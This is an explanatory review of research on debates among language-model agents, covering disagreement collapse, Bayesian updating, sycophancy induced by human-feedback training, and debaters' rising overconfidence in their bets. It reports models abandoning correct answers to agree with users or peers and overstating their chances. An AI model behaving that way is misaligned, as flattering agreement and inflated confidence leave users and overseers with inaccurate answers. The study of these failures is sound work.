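# Premature consensus and rising overconfidence in debates among language-model agents

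## How language-model debates work and how a good debater should update

In multi-agent debate, several language-model agents answer a question or argue a motion, then read each other's text and respond over one or more rounds. An agent is one running instance of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, with its own instructions and record of the conversation. The agents in a debate may be copies of one model or come from different developers. Some researchers use debate to get more accurate answers than a single model gives. Others study it as a way for people to supervise models that have more knowledge than their supervisors.

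Experiments have found two opposite failures. Agents that are free to change their answers often agree too early and lose correct answers. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) call it "disagreement collapse" when a debate starts with disagreement and at least one correct answer but does not end with every agent correct. Prasad and Nguyen found in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) that agents that have to defend a fixed side tend to grow more confident of winning with each round. The candidate explanations are a trained tendency to agree, poor self-assessment, and the statistical effects of pooling similar models. Weighing them requires knowing what the agents see in each kind of debate and how much a disagreement should change their views.

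### Three ways to run a debate

In peer debate all agents share the aim of finding the right answer and may change their answers freely. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the usual design, mostly with three copies of GPT-3.5-turbo and two rounds. Each agent first answers the question alone and gives its reasoning. The experimenters' program then pastes the other agents' responses into each agent's conversation and requests an updated answer, and it repeats this for a set number of rounds. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, write one such round as

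$$g_i^t \sim l_i(P(q, o_i^t, g_i^{t-1}))$$

Here $g_i^t$ is the response of agent $i$ in round $t$, $l_i$ is the model behind that agent, $P$ is the debate prompt, $q$ is the question, $o_i^t$ is the other agents' responses from the previous round, and $g_i^{t-1}$ is the agent's own previous response. All agents revise simultaneously and see each other's new answers only in the next round, so two agents that defer to each other will swap answers. After the last round, a majority vote among the final answers decides the result.

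The prompt presents the peers' responses as solutions from other agents, with instructions to use them as additional advice, examine them along with the agent's own solution, and give an updated answer. It doesn't include how often the other agents are right. Wynn and colleagues were still using nearly the same wording in 2025. Small changes in the wording affect the results. When Du and colleagues told agents to base the update on the others' opinions, without the phrase about advice, the agents converged sooner and their final answers were worse.

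In one of Du and colleagues' examples, the procedure works as its designers intended. A treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent arrives at a total of 225 gems by guesswork, while the other calculates that there are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and correctly answers 595. After reading this solution, the first agent corrects the number of rubies but gets the number of emeralds wrong, and answers 560. In the next round it adopts 595, which the other agent has kept throughout. The first agent's change from a wrong answer to a right one is a beneficial switch, and the reverse is a harmful switch.

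In a debate before a judge, the judge makes the final decision, so a debater that gives way loses the argument but does not cast a vote for the wrong answer. In Liang and colleagues (2023), *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, language models act as the affirmative debater, the negative debater and the judge. The affirmative debater speaks first, and each debater sees the whole debate so far. The general instructions state that the debaters need not fully agree, because the goal is to find the correct answer. The negative debater's own prompt also states that it disagrees with the affirmative side and requires it to give reasons and an answer. The debate runs for up to three rounds, but stops early if the judge decides at the end of a round that it has produced a correct solution. Otherwise, the judge extracts an answer from the transcript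 after the last round.

Some of the disagreement in this design comes from the prompts, and Liang and colleagues varied how much they told the agents to disagree. On a translation task, some antagonism helped, but telling the agents to disagree on every point did not produce the best translations.

In assigned-side debate, each agent is given a side to defend and tries to win. The format grew out of *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In this zero-sum game, two agents see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the proposal, the agents choose their own answers and may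 choose the same one. Irving and colleagues assigned the roles of honest agent and liar only in their experiments.

Later experiments with language models kept the fixed roles. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two models argue for different answers to a question about a story that the judge could not read. In each of three rounds, both debaters saw the arguments from earlier rounds and wrote their next ones simultaneously. Each could first reason in a scratchpad that the other participants never saw. The judge then read the transcript and chose an answer. Prasad and Nguyen also used simultaneous turns, for an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech, but their debates were about policy motions, which have no answer key. An agent in such a debate cannot change sides, so any effect of the opponent's arguments on its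 assessment has to show up in its confidence.

### Why researchers expected debate to help

Du and colleagues modeled debate on how a person checks an exam answer, by solving the problem in two ways and rechecking both if the results differ. Copies of a model tend to give different answers when the model is unsure, so comparing their answers should expose the unreliable ones. Liang and colleagues argued that a model reviewing its own work sticks to its first answer even when that answer is wrong, and that an opponent provides the outside criticism that self-review lacks.

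The first results supported this. Du and colleagues used debate to raise GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on arithmetic from 67.0% for a single agent to 81.8%, while a majority vote without debate reached only 69.0%. In some of their debates, every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still ended with the right one. Liang and colleagues raised the same model's accuracy from 26.0% to 37.0% on 200 arithmetic questions whose intuitive answer is wrong. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, human judges who had not read the story they were asked about reached 88% accuracy with the help of debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo, compared with 60% for judges who saw only the question and the possible answers.

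These results are for old models, and Du and colleagues' come from only a hundred arithmetic problems. Their paper also contains the first warnings about debate. The agents were rather "agreeable", and groups sometimes settled on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it. In 2025, Wynn and colleagues reported that debate lowered accuracy across a whole benchmark of multiple-choice common-sense questions. They tested ten groups made up of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In all ten, the vote after debate was less accurate than a vote on the first answers, by between 0.8 and 8.0 percentage points, though the smallest drops are well within the sampling error.

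### Measuring confidence

The simplest way to learn how sure a model is of its answer is to ask it for a number or phrase expressing its confidence, called its stated confidence. When Du and colleagues did this, copies of the same model reported high confidence in every answer, even though they gave different answers to the same question.

Prasad and Nguyen had each debater bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory after every speech and explain its reasoning. They told the debaters to treat the number as dollars, and they hid the bets and explanations from the opponent. Keeping the bet private was meant to remove the motive to bluff. The bet is still self-reported, and it reflects the model's confidence that it will win rather than its confidence that it is right.

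Token probability bypasses the model's own report. Before a language model produces the next piece of text (a token), it computes a score for every candidate. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, put two-option questions to Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and read off the scores for "a" and "b" at the point where the model was about to name its choice. They converted the scores $x_i$ into probabilities with the formula

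$$\text{confidence}_i = \frac{\exp(x_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j/\tau)}$$

The number $\tau$, called the temperature, controls how extreme the probabilities are. At $\tau = 1$ they are the model's raw probabilities, and a larger $\tau$ pulls them towards an even split. Kumaran and colleagues chose $\tau = 3.3$ because it made the probabilities best match the model's actual success rate. This value turns a raw probability of 99% into about 80%.

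A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. After the correction, Gemma's error was 0.09, or nine percentage points. Good calibration alone does not make confidence informative. A model that is right three times in four and reports 75% confidence on every question has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report how well confidence separates the two.

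Researchers have not settled whether token probability or stated confidence deserves more trust. Prasad and Nguyen, summarizing earlier work, write that token probabilities are fairly well calibrated after a model's initial training on text, but less so after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage that rewards responses people prefer. On factual questions, stated confidence has sometimes done better than token probability.

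### How far a disagreement should move an agent

Suppose an agent is 80% sure of its answer to a question with two options, and its confidence is well calibrated. A peer that is right 70% of the time on such questions picks the other option. How sure should the agent be now?

Imagine 100 questions of this kind. The agent is right on 80 of them, and on 30% of those the peer errs and disagrees, which makes 24 disagreements. On the 20 questions that the agent gets wrong, the peer is right 70% of the time and so disagrees on 14. Of the 38 disagreements in total, the agent is right in 24, or about 63%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same figure:

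$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63$$

The agent should keep its answer and be less sure of it. If another peer, equally reliable and independent of the first, also disagrees, the same calculation starting from 63% gives about 42%, and the agent should switch. A great deal depends on how reliable the peers are:

| Accuracy of each peer | Agent's confidence if one peer agrees | If one peer disagrees | If two independent peers disagree |
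|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 86% | 73% | 64% |
| 70% | 90% | 63% | 42% |
| 80% | 94% | 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 97% | 31% | 5% |

On a two-option question, an agent should change its answer when one peer disagrees without giving reasons only if the peer's reliability exceeds the agent's confidence in that answer. In the worked example, it would be a mistake for the agent to switch answers after the first disagreement or to become more confident.

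Kumaran and colleagues applied this standard to real models. They told the model that another language model with a stated accuracy, such as 70%, had chosen a particular option, then compared the model's final confidence with the Bayesian figure. The adviser was fictitious, so they could choose its accuracy and its answer. But they also described it as trained on exactly the same dataset. Their formula uses only the stated accuracy, so it treats the adviser's errors as independent of the model's own, which could reasonably be doubted given that description.

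When several peers dissent, their independence matters a good deal. Suppose that each peer is still right 70% of the time, but the second peer duplicates the first peer's answer on half of all questions. Two dissents then lower the agent's confidence in its answer from 80% to about 57%, so it should keep that answer. If the peers were independent, its confidence would fall to 42% and it should switch. Switching becomes the wrong choice once the second peer duplicates the first on more than about a fifth of questions. Copies of one model, the usual participants in peer debate, are likely to share errors.

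The calculation also ignores the reasons debaters give and counts each peer's answer only as a vote. An agent that can check a peer's working may rightly switch after a single dissent, as the agent with the 225 gems did, or rightly ignore five peers who all make the same visible mistake. One switch in one transcript is therefore little evidence of how well an agent updates. The Bayesian figures are most useful when agents cannot verify the argument, or as a benchmark over many questions.

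The standard is simpler for assigned-side debate. One side wins and the other loses, so their chances of winning add up to 100%, and the average over all debaters is 50% however unequal the models are. A debater that has just read a damaging rebuttal should lower its bet and its opponent should raise its own, but the average should stay at 50%. In Prasad and Nguyen's set-up, each debater bet after writing its newest speech and before seeing the opponent's, so two well-calibrated debaters could both bet above 50% if each had just written an unusually good speech. Their claim that it is logically impossible for both sides to be highly confident is therefore slightly too strong. Over many debates, though, such cases should cancel out against those in which both debaters had written a poor speech, so an average bet above 50% means that the debaters overrate their chances.

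## The view that agreeable models agree too early

One possible explanation for early agreement is that training has made models sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with another party at the expense of accuracy. Researchers first documented sycophancy between models and their users, so this explanation is correct only if training rewards agreement with users and the habit carries over to other agents.

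### How training could reward agreement

The usual form of the first claim comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a correct answer was challenged with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop for Llama 2.

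The developers of all five assistants had trained them with human feedback. In this method, people choose between pairs of responses, and a second model, the preference model, learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then shifts the assistant towards responses that the preference model scores highly. If people choose agreeable responses a little too often, the preference model learns that bias, and so does the assistant trained on its scores.

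To look for the bias, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 23 features in 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset, then worked out which features predicted people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was small, though, as no feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. People also favored truthful responses.

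The preference model behind Claude 2 had a similar weakness. On 266 misconceptions, it rated a persuasive endorsement of the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually ranked a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it still rated the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Sharma and colleagues had picked each endorsement as the best of 4,096 attempts, so it was probably much more convincing than what an assistant normally writes. Reinforcement learning had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some forms grew during this stage of Claude 2's training, but the model was already sycophantic when the stage began, so earlier training probably contributed too.

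Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when reinforcement learning makes matters worse. Take a prompt in which the user holds a false belief, and let $p$ be the share of the model's responses that endorse it before this training. For light training of strength $\beta$, their result comes to

$$\text{change in } p \approx \beta \, p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}})$$

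where $\bar r_{\text{agree}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{correct}}$ are the average scores that agreeing and correcting responses receive. Sycophancy grows if agreement scores higher on average. The factor $p(1-p)$ means that training has little to amplify in a model that almost never endorses the belief in the first place.

They then used publicly available preference models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many such prompts. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses increased agreement with the user's error on those prompts and reduced it on the others, so the net effect depends on the mix of prompts. In the one pair of models they compared before and after reinforcement learning, the later version was more sycophantic.

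The newest check of the preference data weakens this account further. Because agreement is often the right response, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) graded both how strongly a response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the Anthropic data, people preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. For invalid moral and interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters still favored the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favored the less agreeable one.

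The bias may also come from language models, which developers use to grade responses during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with grading instructions that emphasized values such as empathy and social harmony. When a claim needed correction, the resulting model endorsed it about three percentage points more often than versions trained with those values played down. They deliberately chose values likely to produce this result, so the experiment shows that grading by models can cause sycophancy but gives little evidence of how much sycophancy in commercial models comes from it.

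### From users to other agents

A debate prompt presents peers' answers much as it would present a user's opinion, so a model's tendency to agree with users could plausibly extend to peers to some extent.

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) measured how much a model's tendency to adopt an answer depends on who is said to have given it. They asked four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, yes-or-no questions and added that a group of friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. They invented these answers, which were wrong half the time, and gave no reasons for them. When nine experts were said to have given a wrong answer to a reading-comprehension question, the models gave that answer 36.5% of the time. They did so 16.0% of the time when the wrong answer was attributed to nine language models, about the same as for friends. Bajaj and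 Tiganj suggest that training which rewards cooperative behavior may also teach models to defer to any answer presented as the view of others.

However, their numbers are not strong evidence that models defer to peers. The models got 10–12% of these questions wrong without any group, so nine unanimous language models raised the error rate by only about five percentage points. By the Bayesian standard this is too little, because an agent that is 90% sure of its answer and meets nine independent dissenters, each right just 60% of the time, should be only 19% sure afterwards. The models either gave other language models very little weight or, in effect, treated the nine as near-copies of one another.

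Real debaters also give reasons, and reasons seem to make a large difference. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared three ways of presenting a wrong suggestion in experiments on probability questions. Performance fell by 34% in relative terms when the suggestion came with a plausible justification written by a model, compared with 11% and 7% for the other two presentations. Some of the strongest models, such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, were very vulnerable to the justified suggestion. A wrong peer in a debate supplies the same kind of text. But a model that accepts a plausible wrong argument may be bad at checking arguments rather than eager to agree.

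Two further experiments bear on whether approval plays any part in early agreement. *Not One Belief* (2026) separates the social part of a challenge ("I think you are wrong") from the alternative answer that usually comes with it. For short factual questions, the alternative answer accounted for almost all of the challenge's effect. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on questions they had answered correctly. It attributed the same wrong answer to different sources. The models followed a user somewhat more often than a neutral third party, but followed an apparently credible outside source far more often than either.

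They also varied who would see the model's answer. In one condition it was the user, who could reply, and in the other it was only an independent grader. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both, which counts against approval-seeking as the cause. However, the instructions in both conditions stated that only factual correctness affected the score, which may have suppressed any tendency to please.

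Shapira, Cheng and Orgad conclude that sycophancy is part of a broader tendency to revise answers in response to whatever the prompt contains. In a comparison that included both correct and wrong suggestions, Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and a trustworthy source's 27% of the time. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. When the researchers disabled a small set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, the models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

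These results, which come from 2026 models, partly support the agreeableness view of debates. They make it more plausible that a model that gives way to users will also give way to peers. But they also suggest that the agent gives way because it puts too much weight on the text in its context, with little concern for harmony. Either cause would lead to premature consensus, but the two explanations differ on whether a less deferential agent would also learn less from a peer that is right.

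### How Yao and colleagues measured sycophancy in debates

Yao and colleagues made the most direct attempt to connect agreeableness with the loss of correct answers. They define a sycophantic agent as one that agrees excessively with another agent, "prioritizing harmony over fulfilling its designed communication objectives". A sycophantic debater abandons a correct answer to match a peer's wrong one, and a sycophantic judge repeats a polished or confident argument without assessing it.

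At any point in a debate, the group is in one of four states:

- Positive agreement: every agent has the correct answer.
- Negative agreement: every agent has the same wrong answer.
- Positive disagreement: the agents disagree and at least one is correct.
- Negative disagreement: the agents disagree and all are wrong.

Writing these as PA, NA, PD and ND, with 0 for the first answers, the disagreement collapse rate is

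$$\text{DCR} = \frac{|(NA_{\text{final}} + ND_{\text{final}} + PD_{\text{final}}) \cap PD_0|}{|PD_0|}$$

It is the share of debates starting in positive disagreement that do not end with everyone correct. The negative agreement rate looks at a single step from round $r$ to the next:

$$\text{NAR} = \frac{|(NA_{r+1} + ND_{r+1}) \cap PD_r|}{|PD_r|}$$

Suppose two agents debate 100 questions, and 20 debates start in positive disagreement, with one agent correct. After the first exchange, both agents are correct in five of these 20 debates, both give the same wrong answer in four, they give different wrong answers in one, and one agent is still correct in ten. The negative agreement rate for this step is (4 + 1)/20, or 25%. By the end, both agents are correct in eight of the 20, both give the same wrong answer in six, they give different wrong answers in one, and one agent is still correct in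 five. The collapse rate is (6 + 1 + 5)/20, or 60%.

Yao and colleagues present the negative agreement rate as a measure of how often an individual agent abandons a correct answer, but the formula tracks only the state of the group. If a correct agent and an incorrect agent swap answers, one of them has abandoned a correct answer, but the group stays in positive disagreement, so the formula doesn't count the switch. The same happens when one of two correct agents in a group of three abandons its answer.

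The sycophancy score is supposed to capture how an agent changed its mind. After each disagreement, another model, GPT-5-mini, compares the agent's new response with each peer's previous one and gives a number from 0 for independent reasoning to 100 for a pure echo. Yao and colleagues average these over the $N$ peers and $R$ rounds:

$$\text{SS} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\text{BlindReasoning}(E_{a,r+1}, E_{n,r})$$

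Here $E_{a,r+1}$ is the new response of agent $a$ and $E_{n,r}$ is peer $n$'s previous response. If an agent has one peer and receives 60 in one round and 80 in the next, its score is 70.

### How often the debates collapsed

The debaters were Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, in groups of two or three, and each debate ran for five rounds. Yao and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and also used the validation set of CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The results without a judge are below. "Best alone" is the accuracy of the group's stronger model on its own.

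| Group | MMLU-Pro: best alone | After debate | Collapse rate | CommonsenseQA: best alone | After debate | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Qwen | 66.46% | 66.60% | 62.67% | 85.50% | 83.62% | 81.71% |
| 2 Llama | 62.90% | 62.00% | 62.14% | 85.01% | 83.70% | 86.36% |
| 1 Qwen, 1 Llama | 66.46% | 65.80% | 55.31% | 85.50% | 81.00% | 80.41% |
| 3 Qwen | 66.46% | 72.10% | 31.66% | 85.50% | 85.59% | 43.36% |
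| 3 Llama | 62.90% | 65.20% | 36.62% | 85.01% | 84.52% | 49.35% |
| 2 Qwen, 1 Llama | 66.46% | 73.00% | 27.46% | 85.50% | 85.91% | 43.32% |
| 1 Qwen, 2 Llama | 66.46% | 70.40% | 33.33% | 85.50% | 84.93% | 51.57% |

On CommonsenseQA, pairs that started with one correct agent failed to agree on the correct answer at least 80% of the time. Groups of three did much better, and on MMLU-Pro debate raised accuracy by several points for every group of three. Debate beat the best single model in seven of the 14 results and did worse in the other seven.

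A high collapse rate does not show that agents gave in, because it also includes debates that end with the agents still disagreeing. In five of the 12 collapses in the invented example, one agent resisted its peer and still had the correct answer after the last round. Two agents that never changed any answer would have a collapse rate of 100%, so the rate cannot be used to distinguish stubborn agents from sycophantic ones.

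Agreeableness can even lower the rate. If two of three agents are correct, the group can fully agree on the right answer only if the third gives up its own, which an agent that always defers to the majority will do. Conformity may therefore partly explain the lower rates for groups of three, along with the greater chance that the majority started out correct.

The rate also changes meaning when a judge decides, because the judge must pick one answer and no debate can end in disagreement. When Yao and colleagues added a Qwen3-32B judge, the collapse rate for two Qwen agents on CommonsenseQA fell from 81.71% to 41.27%. A judge that chose at random between one correct and one wrong answer would give a rate of 50%. With two Qwen agents and one Llama agent on the same questions, adding the judge raised the collapse rate from 43.32% to 59.09%. Accuracy also rose slightly, from 85.91% to 86.65%,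 so the collapse rate is a poor guide to how well the group does in judged debates.

Each rate is based on few debates, because most start with everyone agreeing. Yao and colleagues report that on MMLU-Pro about 10% of cases start in positive disagreement and fail to reach positive agreement. This fits a collapse rate of about 62% only if the 10% is a share of all the questions, which would mean that around 160 of the 1,000 debates started in positive disagreement. A rate from 160 debates has a standard error of roughly four percentage points, or a 95% margin of about eight points either way. The difference between pairs and groups of three is far too large to be due to chance, but the differences among the pairs on MMLU-Pro could be.

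### The link between echoing and lost answers

The strongest evidence that sycophancy causes the collapse is correlational. Across the CommonsenseQA settings, debaters with higher sycophancy scores also had higher negative agreement rates, with a correlation of 0.902. For judges, the correlation between sycophancy score and collapse rate was 0.639. The Llama debaters had higher sycophancy scores than the Qwen debaters, and Yao and colleagues link this to their more frequent collapses. Sycophancy was also higher in pairs than in groups of three, consistent with the collapse rates.

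The two measures overlap by construction. The grader is told to look for signs that an agent changed its response to match others without independent reasoning. When a correct agent in a pair adopts its peer's wrong answer, the change counts as a loss in the negative agreement rate, and the grader sees a response that changed to match the peer's. A sizable correlation is therefore almost guaranteed unless agents usually explain such changes with their own analysis. The correlation of 0.902 does suggest that they usually don't, but it is much weaker evidence of a cause than it appears.

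Even the lack of independent analysis is hard to interpret. The debaters had to keep their explanations to 100 words, and Yao and colleagues had switched off Qwen's longer reasoning mode, so an agent that had rechecked the problem had little room to show it. The grader also didn't receive the correct answer. An agent that recognizes a better solution and adopts it in a few words can get the same high score as one that gives in. Comparing the scores for harmful and beneficial switches would be a better test, since an agent that agrees too readily should echo the others in both.

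Yao and colleagues found that sycophancy scores were usually lowest in the first round and rose as the debate continued, and they recommend stopping after two or three rounds. On the agreeableness view, agents give in after repeated disagreement. But agents also run out of new things to say, and a fifth-round response that repeats earlier arguments will look sycophantic whatever its cause. Other experiments better isolate the influence of peers by comparing debaters with agents that reconsider their answers alone.

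### Peacemakers and troublemakers

Yao and colleagues also varied agreeableness directly. They wrote eight sets of instructions, ranging from one for a "troublemaker" that puts accuracy first, even if this means disagreeing, to one for a "peacemaker" that primarily tries to please the other agents, even if this means being less accurate. With the standard instructions as a ninth level, they tested all 45 combinations for two copies of the same model and all 81 for a Qwen agent paired with a Llama agent.

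More agreeable instructions generally made the results worse. On CommonsenseQA, the accuracy of two Qwen agents ranged from 81.98% to 83.87% and was lowest when both were peacemakers. The mixed pair's accuracy ranged from 78.95% to 82.06% and was highest when both agents were troublemakers. The largest gap between the best and worst combinations was 5.9 percentage points, for a mixed pair on MMLU-Pro. Because the experimenters controlled the instructions, these results are better evidence than the correlation that making agents more agreeable harms a debate.

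It is less clear that agreeableness explains the failures of ordinary debates. If it did, making the agents less agreeable should recover most of the lost accuracy. On the 1,221 questions in CommonsenseQA's validation set, a single Qwen agent answered about 23 more correctly than two debating Qwen agents did. The best persona combination recovered about three of those 23, and the best combination for the mixed pair recovered about 13 of 55. Picking the best of 45 or 81 combinations would produce some improvement by luck alone.

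Defenders of the view can reply that a line of instructions is too weak to undo a habit learned in training. They may well be right, and this would explain why the peacemaker instructions affected the two Qwen agents more than the troublemaker instructions did. If so, the grid cannot show how much accuracy a truly independent debater would keep.

Yao and colleagues recommend combining peacemakers with troublemakers, because some agreeableness lets an agent accept a peer's correct answer. Their best group of three on CommonsenseQA had such a mix, but their best pair did not, and the differences are small. Giving judges the same instructions made hardly any difference. Remedies such as CONSENSAGENT, which refines prompts to discourage copying, are based on a similar view of the problem.

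### Agents that side with a mistaken user

The debates described so far involved only agents. In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) added a user who always endorsed a wrong answer, to test whether agents support the user against their own judgment and whether this spreads. They tested six open models, ranging in size from Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B to Qwen2.5 32B, on 250 questions from MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro.

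They first asked each model the question neutrally, to learn its own answer, then stated the user's answer and asked whether it was correct. Their first measure, the agreement rate, is the share of all questions on which the model endorses the user's wrong answer. Some of those endorsements are honest mistakes. Stance-change sycophancy leaves these out by considering only the set $K$ of questions on which the model's own answer differed from the user's:

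$$\text{SCS} = \frac{\text{questions in } K \text{ on which the model endorses the user's answer}}{|K|}$$

Suppose a model, answering 100 questions on its own, gives the user's wrong answer to 10 of them. It later endorses the user's answer on 8 of those 10 and on 18 of the other 90. Its agreement rate is 26%, and its stance-change sycophancy is 18/90, or 20%. A third measure, confident sycophancy, averages over the same 90 questions the probability the model assigns to endorsing the user.

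The neutral answer is the closest thing here to a private opinion, but the two prompts differ in more than the user's presence. With the neutral prompt, the model chooses among four options, while with the other it checks only one. A model that barely prefers option B might accept option C when someone proposes it, even if nobody claims that C is correct.

In the group discussions, all six models judged the user's claim over five rounds, seeing one another's latest verdicts. Each verdict was a single word, "correct" or "incorrect", so no agent could persuade another with an argument. Accuracy fell as the discussion went on. In a conference poster on the study, Kasprova and colleagues conclude that discussion amplifies sycophancy as agents converge on the user's wrong answer. The decline is consistent with this, but an agent that moves to the user's side may be following peers who already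 agree with the user. The prompt also repeated the user's claim in every round, which could have shifted agents' verdicts even without peers.

To trace the spread, Kasprova and colleagues credited each change of verdict to the peers who already held the new verdict. With five peers, an equal share would be 20% each. Qwen2.5 3B received only 14–19% of the credit, but the similarly small Llama 3.2 3B received 23–27%, more than any other model, which suggests it had the most influence. However, there were only two possible verdicts, so every change was credited to all the peers on the other side. An agent often in the minority could therefore get credit for changes it did not cause.

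Majority accuracy rose by 10.5 percentage points when each agent saw a ranking of how readily its peers sided with mistaken users, and by about 14 points in a second test on 15 new subjects. Agents that discounted votes from sycophantic peers got more questions right, which supports the idea that those votes had been lowering accuracy. Part of the benefit may come from the warning itself, because even randomly assigned labels generally reduced agreement with the user, though by less than the real rankings.

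The models also sided with the user against their own answers less often than the title suggests. Kasprova and colleagues tested the models alone on all 57 MMLU subjects and describe stance-change sycophancy as "rare but concentrated when it appears". Most combinations of model and subject showed none. Qwen2.5 14B had the most, with high rates in subjects such as abstract algebra, while Qwen2.5 32B had almost none in any subject. They then chose two of the five discussion subjects partly because sycophancy was highest there, so the discussions probably overstate how common it is. The near-zero result for Qwen2.5 32B is a problem for the agreeableness view because pairs of Qwen3-32B, a model of the same size from the next generation, failed to agree on the correct answer in 82% of the CommonsenseQA debates that began with one agent holding it. Either models that resist a mistaken user do not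 also resist a mistaken peer, or something other than agreeableness caused many of those failures.

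## The view that debating models become too sure of winning

Prasad and Nguyen found that, on average, their debaters overrated their chances of winning from the start and became still surer after reading the other side's arguments. An agent that is too eager to agree should instead lose confidence when an opponent argues against it, even if its instructions forbid it to change sides. The finding supports a different view of what goes wrong in debates, which is that models judge their own performance poorly, overrating their own case and giving too little weight to the evidence against it.

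### The experiment

The ten debaters were two models each from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, all dating from 2024 or early 2025. They ranged from small models such as GPT-4o-mini to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the reasoning models o3-mini and QwQ-32B. The six motions were policy proposals, for example that the G20 countries should share a single carbon market. The proposition argued for the motion and the opposition argued against it.

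Each debater placed its first bet after its opening speech, before reading anything by its opponent. It placed its last bet after its closing speech, when it had read two of the opponent's three speeches.

Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates in each of four conditions. In one, different models debated each other. A strong model could reasonably expect to beat a weak one, so in the other three, each model debated an equally skilled copy of itself. In one of these three, the researchers also told each debater that it had exactly a 50% chance of winning. In another, the opponent could see the bets.

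| Condition | Average opening bet | Average closing bet | Debates in which both closing bets were above 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Copies, told the odds are even | 50.0 | 57.1 | 0% |
| Copies, with public bets | 63.5 | 74.2 | 33.3% |

The average opening bet across all four conditions was 62.62. From opening to closing, the average rose by between 7 and 11 points in every condition, even when debaters were told their chances were even. That instruction did lower the opening average to 50 and kept the closing average much lower than in the other conditions.

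### Why no judge is needed

Policy motions have no answer key, and a judge's verdict might be mistaken or biased. Prasad and Nguyen avoided this problem by using the fact that the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%, whoever the judge is. If both debaters bet 75, their bets add up to 150, so at least one of them is too confident, although the bets alone do not show which.

In the debates between different models, the two opening bets added up to about 146 on average and the two closing bets to about 167. Occasional debates in which both sides had good reason to bet high can't explain this. If both sides bet at least 75 in 61.7% of debates, the two bets in the remaining debates would have to add up to less than 20 on average to bring the overall average down to 100, or 50 per debater, and they did not.

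The appendix also sorts the 240 debates by their closing bets. Both bets were above 75 in 32.5% of debates, both were between 51 and 75 in 29.2%, and one was in each range in 25.8%. Both sides therefore rated themselves more likely to win than to lose in about 87.5% of debates. The main text gives this share as 61.7%, which leaves out the debates with one bet in each range. That number is easy to misread because, by coincidence, it is also the share of debates between different models in which both closing bets were above 75.

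The rise in average confidence matters as much as its level, because a strong rebuttal should raise one debater's bet and lower the other's, leaving the average unchanged. A ten-point rise in the average means that debaters with reason to be more confident raised their bets, while those with reason to be less confident did not lower theirs by as much.

These results all come from debates on six public policy motions. With sixty debates per condition, the averages are clearly well above 50 on these motions, but six motions are too few to show how much the effect varies with the subject. Policy debates may especially encourage overconfidence, because a debater can nearly always find another argument for its side. That is harder to do after an opponent exposes an arithmetic mistake.

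### Human debaters
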